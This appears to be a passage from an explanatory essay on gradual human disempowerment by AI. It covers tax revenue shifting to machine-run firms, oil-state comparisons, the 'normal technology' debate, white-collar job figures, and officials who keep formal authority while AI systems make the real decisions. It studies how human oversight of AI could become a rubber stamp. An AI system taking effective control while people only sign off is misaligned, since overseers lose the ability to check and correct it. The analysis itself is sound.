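| Share of wages that becomes profit | Federal revenue | Share of revenue from wages | Share from company profits |
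|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.9 trillion | 68 percent | 11 percent |
| Half | $4.6 trillion | 37 percent | 40 percent |
| Nine-tenths | $4.3 trillion | 8 percent | 67 percent |

The government would not go bankrupt. Even in the last row, its revenue falls by only 13 percent, and Congress could make up the difference by raising the tax on profits. Revenue might well rise, because the example leaves out economic growth and the taxes shareholders would pay on their dividends. But companies often pay less than the full rate and can move profits abroad, which would reduce revenue.

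The government would come to rely less on workers and more on machine-run firms. A government that gets two-thirds of its revenue from wages loses money if many people are too ill, badly educated or angry to work. If it gets two-thirds from machine-run firms, it loses far more when those firms leave the country or stop growing than when people don't work. It would also have to spend much more on people who had lost their wages, so those people would depend on it more.

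Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' earnings. Oil supplied about 60 percent of Saudi Arabia's government revenue in 2024, a little less than the share from machine-run firms in the last row. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages and holds no national elections, but it provides them with free healthcare and many public jobs. Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its government revenue from oil. It had an elected parliament with real power, but the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution.

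Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most secure democracies. It had been democratic for decades before it found its large oil fields in 1969. Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Michael Ross concluded in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect.

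This evidence suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs much money from its citizens. It is less reassuring about AI, because oil replaces only citizens' taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and run its ministries, and even the Saudi government needs soldiers who will obey. Machines could eventually replace those people as well.

### Owners, voters and pensioners

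A simple reply is that people's rights do not depend on being useful. A five-year-old can own a house. A pensioner has the same vote as a working surgeon, and may live comfortably for decades on other people's work. Neither the child nor the pensioner has to be the most capable person in the country, or even able to earn a living. If people owned the machines and kept their votes, they could tax the profits, share them out and retire.

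The law supports this reply. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds of person. Human beings count simply because they are human, while companies and other bodies count only because a state has decided they should. A state could give an AI system the same status as a company, but none has to, and Chesterman thinks that at present none should. No court would have to conclude that machines could vote or own land, however intelligent they became.

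But children and pensioners are a special case. Almost everyone who works was once a child, expects to grow old and loves a child or a pensioner. Working people also run the government that protects both groups. If machines did all the work, humanity would be like a country made up only of pensioners, with no younger people who expected to join them. Humanity's security would depend on the machines staying obedient or on people being able to enforce their rights.

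Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital, including the machines themselves, would not protect people from losing control either. An owner who does not understand her business has to rely on whoever runs it. She may receive dividends for years without knowing whether the managers could have paid her twice as much. Most people also own very little capital, so they would need the state to give them a share before they lost the power to demand one.

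Legal rights have also not always followed ability. For centuries English common law treated a married woman and her husband as one legal person, although she was no less capable than he was. Chesterman describes the recognition of women, slaves and indigenous peoples as a political achievement won through long struggles. Rights won through politics can last long after the conditions that produced them, but people with no bargaining power may find them harder to defend.

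Machines do not need legal rights to gain influence. Software already trades and enters into contracts, and the law treats what it does as an act of the person or company using it. A company run entirely by AI could own factories and pay for lobbying while a few human shareholders remained its owners on paper.

### Would people move into directing machines?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the motors, and the benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because companies have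 to reorganise and regulators demand evidence of safety. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it, just as factory work has often shifted from shaping metal by hand to watching over the machines that do it. They think companies will pay for this because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Companies can keep control without having a person approve every action. They can audit a system before using it, limit what it can access, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

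Programming is a good test, since AI is especially strong there and companies have adopted it very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has taken over much of the writing. One study they cite followed 100,000 developers and found that AI agents led them to produce eight times as many lines of code but release only 30 percent more software. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people still limit the pace of the first and last steps, and they compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

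Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not stop gradual disempowerment, which could still happen over forty years. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs up to 2035 but does not think this is the main question. Adoption can also be much faster than it was with electric motors, as it has been in programming, at least where companies do not have to rebuild anything.

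Writers disagree about whether directing machines will remain a job for people. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not also learn to manage other AI systems. Companies could record human supervisors at work and train models on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can use it to make that decision equally well, so human judgment becomes valuable at a higher level. Software keeps getting more complicated, and they think this process has no ceiling. They add that societies can use laws and professional rules to require that people remain accountable, even if machines can work without human help.

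Decisions may keep getting more complicated without limit, but there could easily be a limit to how complicated a decision a person can make well. A crane operator can see where the load should go and whether it got there, but an engineer who could judge neither the plan nor the result would be accountable without being in control. The legal requirement to keep people accountable is a better answer, although it depends on voters and governments continuing to insist on it when competitors elsewhere do not.

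Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, though he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need "serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but Kapoor and his co-authors expect the reforms to be possible.

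### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but in his view they include no feedback that would counter these losses. People who saw their jobs and votes losing value would organise, and governments might ban some uses of AI or break up the companies. Jedlička expects progress to branch, reverse or jump, and he thinks the fear of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

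This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Hollywood screenwriters, for instance, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. The studios gave in because they needed writers, and the same strike would achieve much less against a studio that could make its films without them. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest while people still have something to withhold, and a later backlash might fail. Conflict could also make matters worse if it led governments to automate their police and armies sooner.

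### Signs in the jobs figures

If gradual disempowerment had begun, we would expect companies to need fewer office workers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than unemployment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

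The timing is a reason to doubt that AI explains most of this. In April 2023 the best language models could not reliably finish an hour's programming, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The gap between employment and an old trend also depends on how long one expects the trend to last. More recently, job openings have grown even in fields that people consider vulnerable to AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the job openings rate reached 4.6 percent in October 2026, up from 4 percent the previous December, with finance and professional services in the lead. However, the hiring rate held steady.

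Layoff reports are even less informative. In March 2025, New York began asking companies whether AI was behind their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor found, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Companies may not answer frankly, and the form cannot count people they never hired. Federal Reserve economists, whom Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, estimate that software engineering employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

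None of these figures measures influence, since people who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, and those who remain employed may spend the day approving a machine's suggestions. The share of national income that goes to workers would be more relevant to the tax example, but in the United States it was falling in the 2000s, long before language models could have been responsible.

### Who really decides?

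*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. In their model, a manager who knows enough about the options picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she accepts her subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough. A better-informed subordinate can therefore have effective control over decisions while the manager keeps the right to make all of them.

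Suppose a minister receives 100 recommendations a month and has time to examine 40 properly, so she effectively makes 40 percent of the decisions. If an AI system lets her department handle 1,000 cases and she still examines 40, her share falls to 4 percent, even though she signs every decision. Hiring more officials would help, but it would use up the savings the department bought the system to get. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in a 2025 essay that a person who has to approve every action often becomes a rubber stamp.

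Chief executives could end up in the same position. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that account is right, even a leading advocate of human control expects people to keep some jobs in which machines make most of the decisions.

Little is known about how far this has gone in governments. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the list does not show how often officials overrule them. In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, although the prime minister kept legal responsibility for it. It would be much harder to notice if an official held the title while a machine made the decisions.

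From 2015, the Australian government used a simple automated calculation, not AI in the modern sense, to decide whether people had received too much in welfare payments. It demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing, and officials had largely stopped checking the results. People were able to challenge the scheme in court because its mistake was crude enough for lawyers to explain to a judge, and the government abandoned the scheme and repaid them. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be much harder to prove.

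Governments say people should stay in control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover other military decisions, such as which building to bomb.

A broader promise of human control might still protect only formal authority. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a machine has chosen takes part in the decision, but she cannot check the evidence or look for another explanation. To give her effective authority, an agreement would have to guarantee her enough time and information to disagree, and both armies would have to accept acting more slowly than they could.
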